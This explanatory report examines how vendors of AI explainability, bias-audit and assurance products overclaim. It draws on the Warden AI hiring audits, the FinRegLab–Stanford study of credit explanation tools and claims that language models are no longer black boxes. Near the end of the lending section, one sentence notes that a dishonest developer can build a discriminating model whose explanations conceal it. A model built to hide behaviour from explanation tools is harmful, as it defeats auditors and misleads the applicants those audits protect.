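# Overclaiming by vendors of AI explainability and assurance products

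## What explainability, bias-audit and assurance products promise

Organisations that use AI to decide who gets a loan or a job often have to show regulators, courts or customers that the decisions are fair and lawful. Many bought the AI from someone else, and a market has grown up to help them, with three main kinds of product. An explainability tool is software that reports which inputs drove a model's output. A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes differ between groups, such as sexes or races. Assurance is a reasoned judgement, meant for others to rely on, that a system meets stated criteria.

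The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It describes the quality of what those companies sell as "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Overclaiming in this market means describing a product as more accurate, fair, safe or lawful than the evidence supports. Judging whether a seller has overclaimed therefore requires establishing exactly what it claimed, which is difficult.

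### A bank with two AI systems

A bank in New York City might buy two AI systems, one to score loan applicants and the other to score applicants for jobs at the bank.

When a US bank refuses a loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require it to notify the applicant and explain aspects of the decision. According to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, a lender that uses AI must still understand where its information comes from and how the model weighs it. The bank buys an explainability tool to help meet these requirements. *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), a white paper from Zest AI, a US company that sells credit models to lenders, describes the tool's job as helping a human understand how inputs such as bankruptcies, on-time payments and income contribute to a score. A typical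 tool takes one rejected applicant, divides the model's prediction among the inputs (often by Shapley values, a method from game theory), and returns the inputs that contributed most to the refusal, which the bank then lists as reasons in its letter to the applicant.

The hiring system brings a different duty, because New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires such tools to have a bias audit, defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The company that sold the bank its hiring system may already have one. Warden AI's *Endorsed AI Audit Report* (2025) is a good example. Endorsed sells software that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and it hired Warden, a London audit company, to test the software every month. For the May 2025 report, Warden took 685,368 past candidates and calculated the share of each group that scored above the overall median. It then divided each group's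 share by the highest share to get the impact ratio. The share was 47.6% for women and 49.9% for men, a ratio of 0.95. The lowest ratio in the report was 0.83, for Hispanic women against Asian men. Warden grades any ratio of 0.8 or higher "Clear".

The bank's board, its insurer and its larger customers may want a broader statement that the bank has its AI under control. Assurance providers sell such statements, modelled on an accountant's opinion on a set of accounts. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from a British government advisory body, lists five things such an opinion needs, which are a relationship between three parties (whoever answers for the system, whoever examines it and whoever relies on the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. AI has no settled equivalent yet. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves,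 Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts and found that "assurance" does not refer to a coherent set of activities. Impact assessments, attempts to provoke harmful outputs and dashboards that write compliance reports automatically are all called assurance.

The bank pays for its explainability tool, while Endorsed, the seller, paid for its own audit. The people who rely on the results are mostly the bank's managers, along with regulators, insurers and customers. A wrong result hurts the applicants, who neither choose nor pay the auditor and may never learn that an audit took place. In CDEI's table of what each participant does to demonstrate that a system deserves trust, the entry for "affected individuals" is "N/A".

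### Four claims

Marketing for these products often merges four claims.

1. The measurement claim: the tool or the auditor measured something.
2. The accuracy claim: the measurement is right.
3. The pass claim: the result met a threshold.
4. The verdict claim: the system is therefore fair, safe or lawful.

Every step down this list needs evidence that the previous step does not supply. The Endorsed report shows how much.

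There is no reason to doubt the measurement claim, since Warden compared scoring rates and published them. Accuracy is harder to judge, because comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each. Warden describes its data as candidates' names and scores, and does not explain how it assigned anyone a sex or a race. The four racial groups in its results add up to 961,675 people, though the stated sample is 685,368. Some candidates may have been counted in more than one group. A careful buyer would want to ask about both points, though neither shows that the ratios are wrong.

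The pass claim depends on what counts as success. Warden counts anyone who scores above the median, but an employer with a thousand applicants may interview only the top fifty, and gaps between groups tend to widen at the top of a distribution. If scores in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, the 0.85 ratio that Warden reports for Hispanic candidates at the median would fall to about 0.66 at a cutoff that let through the top 5% of Asian candidates, well under the 0.8 threshold. Endorsed's actual scores may be distributed differently, so the real ratio could be higher or lower, and a "Clear" at the median doesn't establish whether the tool would pass at a stricter cutoff.

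Warden's report also makes a verdict claim. It says that under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8 or more is acceptable, "indicating that the AI system's outcomes are equitable". A reader in a hurry will remember that sentence better than the disclaimer two pages later, at the end of the report. There Warden openly warns that its findings "do not guarantee the absence of any bias" and that nobody should read the report as a guarantee of fairness. US law also protects older and disabled applicants, and Warden did not test for bias against either group.

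Explainability tools have the same gap. Suppose the bank's tool has perfect fidelity, meaning that its explanations reflect exactly what the model does. If the model treats some group of borrowers unlawfully, the explanations will accurately describe that treatment. An accurate explanation helps the bank write an honest letter and may help someone spot the problem, but it doesn't make the decision fair.

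Vendors can present a measurement as a verdict, usually without saying anything untrue. On 13 April 2026 Whippy (2026), which sells an AI recruiter, announced a certificate from Warden. By Whippy's account, Warden ran 7,760 synthetic candidate profiles through the recruiter, keeping qualifications and experience identical and changing only sex, race or ethnicity. The recruiter scored 0.98, against a pass mark of 0.80. The test measures whether the AI reacts to a demographic signal when everything else is equal. It does not measure how groups of real applicants fare, since their careers and schooling are not equal, and a system can mark people down for a gap in employment without reacting to their sex. Whippy's announcement describes the recruiter as "audited and certified for unbiased hiring" and closes by calling the unbiased AI recruiter "an audited, verified, and publicly documented reality".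 The score may be right, and the recruiter may well be fair, but Warden audited only its responses to matched profiles, which is not enough to show that its hiring is unbiased.

Other customers of the same auditor make claims of different strengths. Belisle (2026), in *Findem completes independent AI bias audit with Warden AI*, wrote in January that Findem, a recruiting-software company, had "completed an independent bias audit", which claims only that bias was measured. PageUp (2026), another such company, announced in June that monthly audits had confirmed that its systems "meet Warden AI's highest standards of fairness and transparency". This claims that the systems passed, and attributes the standard to Warden AI. inploi's undated page *Fair, transparent and audited* includes the phrase "no measurable bias across gender, race, or intersectional bias". Tribepad describes third-party assurance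 in general as "independent validation that AI systems are fair, compliant, and reliable", which presents assurance as a verdict on the systems.

Vendors that sell to lenders tend to make claims about legal compliance. In *Getting model explainability right means everything to AI lending*, Long (2024) wrote for Zest AI of "fully compliant AI credit models that approve more borrowers faster with no added risk". The undated download page for Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* offers "High-fidelity, intuitive, accurate explanations that ensure compliance". A test of the products would have to address these claims, which are not in themselves evidence against the products.

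### Why buyers cannot easily check

The bank could ask to examine the model, but the seller would probably refuse. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that companies tightly control access, even for auditors, to protect trade secrets. They argue that auditors should at minimum get black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. This is useful, but it cannot reveal whether the developers followed good practice. Assurance providers told British officials that a lack of information hampers their work, and the officials noted that audited firms may withhold details, citing commercial confidentiality. A customer will have even more trouble getting information than an auditor the seller has hired.

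The seller usually commissions the test, and so has a say in what it covers and who hears about it. CDEI warned of "ethics washing", in which companies selectively commission assurance that helps their reputation without addressing the real problems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written by practising auditors, reports that neither the outcomes nor the procedures of most audits are published, often because the client's contract forbids it. A buyer therefore sees the audits that sellers chose to show, and could not tell a company that passed at the first attempt from one that failed three times, changed auditors and published the fourth result.

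A published result also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is concerned with the developers of the most capable models, points out that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Warden's monthly schedule is a sensible response to this, unlike an undated certificate on a web page.

Buyers also have their own reasons to want a certificate. It can help them sell their products. The OECD's *Warden AI*, a catalogue entry describing the service, lists among its benefits that customers can "win more deals, faster". (The OECD, an intergovernmental body, adds that it does not vet or endorse what it lists.) Certificates also offer legal cover. Whippy tells prospective customers that working with a certified vendor "protects your organization", and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help adopters show that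 they took reasonable care. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British trade association techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence and insurers weigh it in coverage decisions. These uses are legitimate, but a compliance officer who needs a document for the file has little reason to ask what the test left out, and some reason not to, because an audit that finds problems is awkward to have on file. Brundage and colleagues describe the effect on the market, where careful developers bear the cost of their care while less careful ones make similar claims for less money.

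### What "independent" and "assured" mean

An auditor is independent if it has no financial or other ties that could sway its findings. Nearly every vendor quoted above calls its audit independent. Warden states that its fees do not depend on the result and that it plays no part in how the tested system works. These are real safeguards, but they do not remove the ordinary pressure on any supplier whose client pays monthly and can leave.

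Definitions of an independent auditor differ. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company it examines, or if the company pays and there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Groves and colleagues call an audit "second-party" if the auditor has a contract with the client and "third-party" if it has none, but they concede that the distinction is less clear in practice and that people call both kinds independent. By their definition, the audits of Endorsed and Whippy are second-party, although Whippy refers to "an independent third party". The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment". According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July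 5, 2023*, an auditor does not qualify if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or has certain employment or financial ties to an employer that uses it.

"Assured" is just as vague. An examination can be thorough or cursory, so a buyer learns very little from the word without some indication of how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of leading AI developers, and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

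### False, unsupported and misleading

Safety-washing means presenting a product as safer or better checked than the evidence shows. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for research that misrepresents general gains in capability as gains in safety. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a company's internal auditing can easily become safety-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* examines the related problem of audit-washing, which it attributes partly to the ambiguity of the word "audit". In law and policy, the word may refer to anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous outside review.

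These labels cover three different faults. If the bank's hiring vendor advertises an impact ratio of 0.95 when the auditor found 0.70, the claim is false, and the auditor's figures are enough to show it. If the vendor advertises a system free of bias but has never tested it, the claim is unsupported. It might be true, but US law requires an advertiser to have evidence before it makes an objective claim about a product. A true claim can also mislead by its scope. The vendor might advertise "independently audited for bias" after the system passed an audit that covered only sex and race, and the bank might conclude that the system also treats disabled applicants fairly.

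*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), on companies that exaggerate their use of AI, distinguishes intentional deception from misleading communication. The same distinction applies to vendors of explainability and assurance products. A marketing department can turn "no issues detected" into "unbiased" in good faith, but a bank that relies on the claim is no better informed than if the vendor had meant to deceive it.

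## Explainability tools sold to lenders, tested by FinRegLab and Stanford

Outsiders have rarely checked how well explainability tools identify why a lender refused credit. The main exception is a study by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches financial technology, and two professors at Stanford's business school. They tested products from seven companies on the same credit models and published the results in April 2022 and an update in July 2023.

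### The duty to give reasons

The two credit laws described in the previous section require a lender to disclose its principal reasons for a refusal, and in many cases for offering worse terms. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the study's report, that regulators discourage lenders from listing more than four reasons but prescribe no method for choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with people who only just passed. Most lenders then translate the result into standard phrases, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

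A lender can read the weight of each input directly from a traditional scorecard with a few dozen inputs, but not from a model with hundreds of inputs that interact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, addressed this problem in two circulars, the first of which was *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). When announcing it, the CFPB (2022) told companies with complex algorithms that they must still give "specific and accurate explanations". According to the law firm Cooley's note *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot state the reason for a refusal. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB also told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of any explanation method that only approximates the model, but did not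 say how.

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), issued in September 2023, covers the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest item if it doesn't describe the real reason.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". But in January 2026 the bureau withdrew a further statement on credit discrimination, as Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* reports. Lenders still owe applicants their reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute. However, the withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit warning to lenders to check whether their explanation method is accurate, which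 was the part of the guidance most relevant to the vendors' products.

### What the vendors said

The seven companies were Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Each wrote a description of itself for the report by Blattner and colleagues. SolasAI said its software lets lenders minimise discrimination "without hurting their business". Stratyfy offered to help lenders find and reduce bias "without introducing regulatory or operational risk". Zest AI promised "more fair and accurate credit underwriting decisions", and Fiddler promised a way to "build trust into AI". Arthur said its platform improves accuracy, explainability and fairness, while H2O.ai listed "responsible AI" among its capabilities. RelationalAI described a system for building data applications and made no claim about explanations.

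Zest AI had welcomed the study in advance. In *Finally, An Independent Study Of AI And Fair Lending*, published on the company's site, Budzik (2021) wrote that machine learning in lending had made "great leaps in its fairness and transparency". He also rightly asked how good the products were at giving refused applicants honest answers. The company later promised "high-fidelity" explanations that "ensure compliance", as quoted in the previous section, which assumes that the products do this very well.

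Vendors outside the study also link explanation to fairness. The credit bureau Experian, for example, says in *Fair Lending and Machine Learning Models* that the transparency explanations provide is crucial for "ensuring that lending practices are fair and non-discriminatory".

These statements contain at least three claims: that the explanations are accurate, that they help a lender discriminate less, and that they keep the lender within the law. The study tested the first two fairly thoroughly but could not test the third.

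### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Most of the tools the companies used to find reasons for refusal rely on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the inputs are the players, and the quantity to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for one applicant and its average prediction.

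1. Start with every input unknown, so that the best guess is the average prediction.
2. Reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, and credit each input with the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed.
3. Repeat for every possible order of revealing the inputs, and average each input's credits.

The credits always add up to the gap. An exact calculation needs an expected prediction for every combination of known and unknown inputs, and a model with 652 inputs has more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), the common software package, therefore estimates the credits by sampling.

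Step 2 also doesn't specify how to fill in values for the unknown inputs, which the software must do to compute an expected prediction. There is more than one reasonable way to do it.

Suppose a lender's risk score has two inputs. Input 1 records whether the applicant missed a payment last year (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the score equals input 1. Input 2 records whether the applicant was charged a late fee. Everyone who missed a payment was charged a fee and nobody else was, so input 2 always matches input 1. Half of all applicants missed a payment, so the average score is 0.5. The lender refuses an applicant with a 1 on both inputs and therefore a score of 1. The gap to explain is the 0.5 between this applicant's score and the average.

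One setting varies the inputs independently, filling in an unknown input with a random draw from all applicants regardless of the other input's value. If the missed payment is revealed first, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1, and the late fee then adds nothing. If the late fee is revealed first, the missed payment is still a random draw, so the expected score stays at 0.5 until the missed payment is revealed. The whole increase is therefore attributed to the missed payment in either order.

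The other setting accounts for the correlation. A late fee always means a missed payment, so the expected score rises to 1 as soon as either input is revealed. Whichever input comes first gets the 0.5 increase, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages 0.25.

| | Credit to missed payment | Credit to late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: missed payment revealed first | 0.5 | 0 |
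| Independent: late fee revealed first | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Independent: average** | **0.5** | **0** |
| Correlated: missed payment revealed first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlated: late fee revealed first | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Correlated: average** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

Both settings are defensible. The independent setting matches the formula by giving late fees no credit, but it relies on scores for people who cannot exist, such as someone with a late fee and no missed payment. The correlated setting uses only realistic applicants, but it credits late fees even though the formula ignores them. A refusal letter would give one reason under the independent setting and two equally weighted reasons under the correlated one.

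The disagreement gets worse if the score also rises by 0.8 for anyone with a high card balance, which half of applicants have, independently of their payment record. Our applicant's high balance is credited with 0.4 under either setting (0.8 minus the average contribution of 0.4). With independent inputs, the main reason for the refusal is the missed payment, at 0.5. With correlated inputs, it is the card balance, because the missed payment has dropped to 0.25. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both cases, and neither calculation contains a mistake.

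In real products, this choice is less clear-cut. Kernel SHAP, a widely used version, draws each unknown input separately, as Blattner and colleagues describe, so it may raise someone's debt without changing their debt-to-income ratio. Another version, tree SHAP, partly corrects for links between inputs.

In a model that predicts default, the sign of a SHAP value shows whether an input raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the applicant's predicted risk. Some of the tools in the study ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values regardless of sign, so they could list something that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

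### How the study worked

The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures, a fund that invests in financial technology, paid for the research. All three have some interest in seeing machine learning succeed in lending. But the report describes its methods in detail, and several of its findings are unwelcome to vendors.

The team used real credit reports from one of the three big US bureaus for people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The data included about 650,000 records, split roughly in half between training and testing, with 652 inputs for each person. The models predicted whether someone would default badly within two years of opening a card. About 15% of those with a known outcome did.

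Blattner and colleagues built four models. The two simple ones, a logistic regression (the traditional statistical method) and a small neural network, each used 44 inputs. The two complex ones, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model (which combines many decision trees), used all 652. Four of the companies also contributed their own models. The complex models predicted better. XGBoost scored 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

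Besides the companies' products, the team ran free, open-source tools, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. LIME generates slightly altered versions of a single applicant and fits a straight-line model to the predictions for them. Permutation importance shuffles one input across all applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The team used permutation importance to study disparities between groups and the models' overall behaviour, but not to find reasons for individual refusals.

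### Fidelity: do the reasons match the model?

For the main test, the team picked 3,000 applicants to whom an XGBoost model gave a more than 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal. Five companies took part, and the team added two versions each of SHAP and LIME, making nine sets of answers.

Nobody knows the true reasons inside a model with 652 inputs, so the team measured fidelity indirectly, using two tests. In the first, it looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four inputs the tool named. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the match too. In the second, it improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. In both tests, the team compared the tools' choices with four inputs picked at random.

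| How the four inputs were chosen | Matches approved, complex models | Change in default risk, complex models | Matches approved, logistic regression | Change in default risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On complex models, the tools that ranked inputs by positive SHAP values did well, with only 4% of matches getting through, compared with 33% for random inputs. LIME did barely better than chance, and its worst set of answers let through 42%. The two SHAP tools that ignored the sign let through about 20%. Three of the five company products were among the tools that did well.

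LIME had this problem only on the complex models. On the logistic regression, it produced a larger average fall in default risk than SHAP did, probably because a straight-line approximation suits a model that is already close to a straight line. Demonstrating a tool on a simple model therefore shows little about how it will perform on a complex one, where lenders most need help.

The free tools did not perform significantly better or worse than the commercial ones. A lender may still benefit from paying for a product, for example to get technical support or a connection to its own systems, but this evidence doesn't suggest that commercial tools pick reasons more accurately.

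A good result in these tests also shows only that one set of inputs explains a refusal better than another, not that it is the right set. Even for the best tool, improving all four inputs brought only 15% of refused applicants below the 10% cutoff on the complex models. When hundreds of inputs each contribute a little, any list of four leaves most of the decision unexplained.

The study also didn't test the letters that applicants receive. The data provider hid the names of some inputs, and most of the companies leave it to lenders to translate inputs into the standard phrases. Lenders may also refuse people under rules outside the model, such as a ban on lending to anyone with a bankruptcy, and an explanation of the model won't cover those rules. So a lender can send an unlawful letter even if its tool identifies the right inputs every time. The study doesn't show that any product ensures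 compliance, and it is hard to see how a tool that explains only the model could do so alone.

### Consistency: do the tools agree?

Blattner and colleagues compared the four reasons that different tools gave for the same refusal. Pairs of tools using positive SHAP values, which were the most accurate in the study, agreed on an average of 2.4 reasons for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools agreed on 0.3.

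Some disagreement is harmless because different answers can lead to the same phrase in a letter. For example, one tool might name the change in all outstanding balances and another the change in store-card balances. The team therefore grouped similar inputs and counted again. The report concludes that grouping inputs and accounting for correlations resolves most of the disagreement between accurate tools on complex models.

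The figures for refusals support that only weakly. With 14 groups based on the kind of information, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, agreement between the positive-SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to just 2.25 shared reasons out of 4. It reached 3.1 only with four groups: mortgages, home-equity credit lines, credit cards and everything else. Even the LIME tools then went from 0.3 shared reasons to 2.4, so agreement at that level is easy to achieve and not very informative. Groups that broad also produce vague reasons, such as "something about your credit cards". The correlations are more encouraging, since the inputs that the positive-SHAP tools named were much more closely related than random pairs, but many were still far from interchangeable.

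The report reasonably points out that the law does not require consistency, and that agreeing with a bad tool would not show that a tool is good. But a lender could switch from one accurate tool to another, without changing its model, and start giving a large share of its applicants different reasons.

### Usability: can applicants act on the reasons?

Many people would like a refusal letter to tell them how to get approved next time. US law doesn't require this, but the study tested it because vendors and policymakers have shown interest. For each refused applicant, companies had to propose changes, ideally no more than four, that would get the applicant approved within a year.

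On average, the proposed changes succeeded for 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, 36% with XGBoost, and 27% with the larger neural network. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost by proposing an average of 235 changes per person. The best result on the neural network, 73%, took 538 changes. Many of the proposed changes were also larger than any the team had observed in real borrowers over a year.

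For roughly a third of applicants, none of the inputs that a company named as reasons for refusal were among those it proposed to change. The two lists can differ because the main reason for a refusal may be something the applicant can only wait out, such as an old default. Some of the 3,000 applicants were also so far from approval that no tool could have found them an easy path. Even an accurate list of reasons may not tell an applicant what to change, so vendors should not present it as advice and lenders should not assume that it is.

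### Finding unfairness and reducing it

The other large part of the study concerned discrimination. Under disparate impact doctrine, as regulators applied it to credit at the time, a lender could be liable for a model that disadvantaged a racial group if another model would have met its business needs with less harm. Lenders therefore looked for such "less discriminatory alternatives", and vendors offered to help find them.

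Their traditional approach has two steps. The lender finds the inputs that contribute most to the gap between groups, and then removes or changes them. Blattner and colleagues tested each step separately, comparing Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white ones. (Credit files do not record race, so the team inferred it from names and addresses.)

Many tools did the first step well. The team took an input that a tool had named and rebalanced the data so that both groups had the same distribution of it. With tools that combined SHAP values with information on race, rebalancing one input raised the impact ratio between minority and majority approval rates by 0.17 on average, and the named inputs did better than randomly chosen ones 98% of the time. With three company tools that didn't factor in how much each input mattered to the model, the average gain was 0.06, and the named inputs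 did better than random ones only 19% of the time.

The rebalancing test favours the tools, because equalising one input, such as bankruptcies, also tends to equalise everything correlated with it. In a stricter test, the team changed only the ten inputs each tool had named. For XGBoost, 68% of the answers narrowed the gap in average predicted risk between the groups, but only 4% improved the impact ratio at a 10% cutoff. Whether the tools appear to work depends a good deal on which measure the vendor reports.

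The second step went badly. Two companies recommended dropping the inputs most responsible for the disparity. On XGBoost, the better recommendation made the model fairer but much less accurate, and the other made it less accurate without making it fairer. When hundreds of inputs overlap, the remaining ones can supply much of the information that the lender removed.

Automated searches did far better. One, which the researchers built, trained models both to predict defaults and to keep the gap between groups small, varying the balance between the two aims to produce a range of models. A second added a rival model that tried to detect an applicant's group from the predictions, while the credit model learned to prevent it. A third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, so someone else had to check the results for fairness.

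At a cutoff of 20% predicted risk, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of other applicants, an impact ratio of roughly 0.72. The fairest model from each search raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and other approvals by 2, 0 and 8. The resulting ratios were between about 0.82 and 0.88, above the 0.8 that many lenders use as a benchmark. These models were less accurate because they also approved more people who went on to default. The improvements persisted when the team tested the models on a different population with more minority applicants.

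These results support vendors who sell automated searches. They make SolasAI's promise to reduce discrimination without hurting the lender's business look more plausible, provided that a modest loss of accuracy doesn't count as hurting it. They also weaken the idea that explaining a model is the way to make it fair, because the methods that worked best did not need a list of the inputs causing the disparity, and recommendations based on such lists mostly failed. A vendor who can show a lender where a disparity comes from still has to show that it can reduce it.

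The team also tested how well the tools describe a model as a whole, which banks need for managing risk. Some tools again found the inputs that mattered and could account for much of the change in a model's behaviour when the team applied it to data from a different period. Others did no better than chance.

### Results without names

Buyers cannot tell from the report which of the seven products did well. It gives results under code names, which change from one section to the next so that readers cannot follow a company through the tests. Blattner and colleagues explain that they wanted to protect the companies' anonymity and proprietary methods, and that they never meant to identify winners and losers. Budzik had likewise told Zest AI's readers at the start that "there are no winners in this evaluation".

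The seven companies may well have agreed to take part only because they would be anonymous, and without them there would have been no study. But anonymity means the results are not evidence for or against Zest AI or any other named company. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product had been through an independent study at Stanford, and a buyer would still not know whether the product had beaten a random choice of inputs.

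FinRegLab's summary, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, expresses "cautious optimism" and stresses that no tool was best at everything. It also explains that lenders can test these tools without knowing the true explanations, by comparing them with one another and with simple benchmarks such as random inputs. A bank could therefore ask a vendor to run the matching test on the bank's own model. The result would be a better guide than the published averages, because the study's models were less refined than those lenders use and the products have had several years to change.

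### Claims about explanations since the study

Later work has not always tested fidelity. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, trained three models on about 113,000 loans from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lender, and applied SHAP and LIME to them. They conclude that complex models can reach "the same level of the explainability" as simple ones, and suggest that a lender could base its legally required letters on such explanations of a neural network. Yet they acknowledge that they did not measure the fidelity or stability of the explanations. They also propose scoring explainability on five dimensions, which include consistency and ease of communication but not fidelity, so a tool could do well on all five and still be wrong about why the model refused someone. Their recommendations focus on LIME, which did worst on complex models in the FinRegLab study. LIME might have done better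 on the Prosper data, but they did not test this.

All of these tests assume that the model's developer is not trying to deceive anyone. A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates but whose explanations show no sign of it.

### Useful without being exact

Vendors can reasonably reply to much of this that a tool can be useful without being exact. A developer who suspects a problem with a model needs a short list of places to look, and an approximate list is far better than none. The study supports this, since the better tools consistently beat chance on models that nobody could have understood by reading them. The law allows different methods of choosing reasons, so it can hardly require every lender to arrive at the same four reasons.

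The reply is less convincing for the letters. A developer can check a doubtful lead against the model, but a refused applicant has only the letter. An applicant told that a missed payment was the problem may spend months repairing their payment record, or may dispute a credit report entry that made no difference, while the error that did matter goes uncorrected. The reply also fits badly with the advertising. A vendor that sells its tool as a helpful approximation can fairly ask buyers to tolerate some inaccuracy, but one that advertises "high-fidelity" and "accurate" explanations has made a claim that buyers are entitled to test.

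## Claims to see inside language models

The language models behind chatbots are much harder to explain than credit models. A credit model's inputs have names, such as bankruptcies or card balances, and an explainability tool only has to rank them. Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and pass these through many layers of arithmetic that depend on billions of other numbers, called parameters. An engineer can read any of these numbers but usually can't say what it means, which is why people call the models black boxes. Interpretability is the study of these internal workings, and a few companies now sell products based on it.

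### "Resolved"

Advocates of AI safety rules had argued that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can follow. In 2023 the US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but did not name the advancements. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, signed the statement, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and a dozen others. The firm later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, quote the firm's claim in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book.

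Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem", again without naming any. He was arguing that open-source AI is safe because anyone can inspect it for flaws, as with ordinary open-source software. But a published language model consists mostly of a huge file of parameters, and outsiders can search that file for flaws only if they can tell what the parameters do. The comparison therefore depends on the black-box problem having been solved.

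The statement was false. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that, and added, "It's not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation." Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Casado admitted when pressed that the statement was untrue. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

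This claim is false, not merely unsupported. However, the American rule that advertisers must hold evidence for their claims does not apply, because the claim was made in a policy letter rather than an advertisement.

Some researchers thought their own field had encouraged the mistake. In October 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it could extract understandable features from a very small language model. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, suggested that promotion of this kind of work had led to the policy claim, and worried that "safety washing" might explain the company's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. Commenters replied that Anthropic had openly listed the unsolved problems and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. Casper accepted much of this but maintained that headlines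 such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the misconception. The commenters are right about who was responsible, but Casper's point about headlines matters more for products, because a customer is more likely to read the headline than the list of limitations.

### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, has built its business on the problem that Andreessen Horowitz declared solved. When it raised $150 million in early 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* described every leading model as "a black box" whose behaviour is not well understood by science. Goodfire offered to help make the models understandable.

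Goodfire's first platform was Ember. According to the company's *Announcing our $50M Series A*, Ember decodes a model's neurons "to give direct, programmable access to its internal thoughts". A neuron is a single unit in the network, which produces one number. In 2026 the company introduced Silico, a workspace for companies that train their own models. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model and reports the results. The agent costs $1,000 a month, according to Labenz's *Thinking in Silico*, the notice for an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

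On its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises customers that they can "See inside every prediction". It says they can find out whether a prediction comes from "real understanding" of, say, biology or from accidental patterns in the data, and can diagnose failures before they happen in production. The page gives no error rates or comparisons with other methods. "See inside every prediction" could mean only that the software displays something about each prediction, which is easy to achieve. It could also mean that what the software displays is true, which would require evidence. The claim is untested, but it may be correct.

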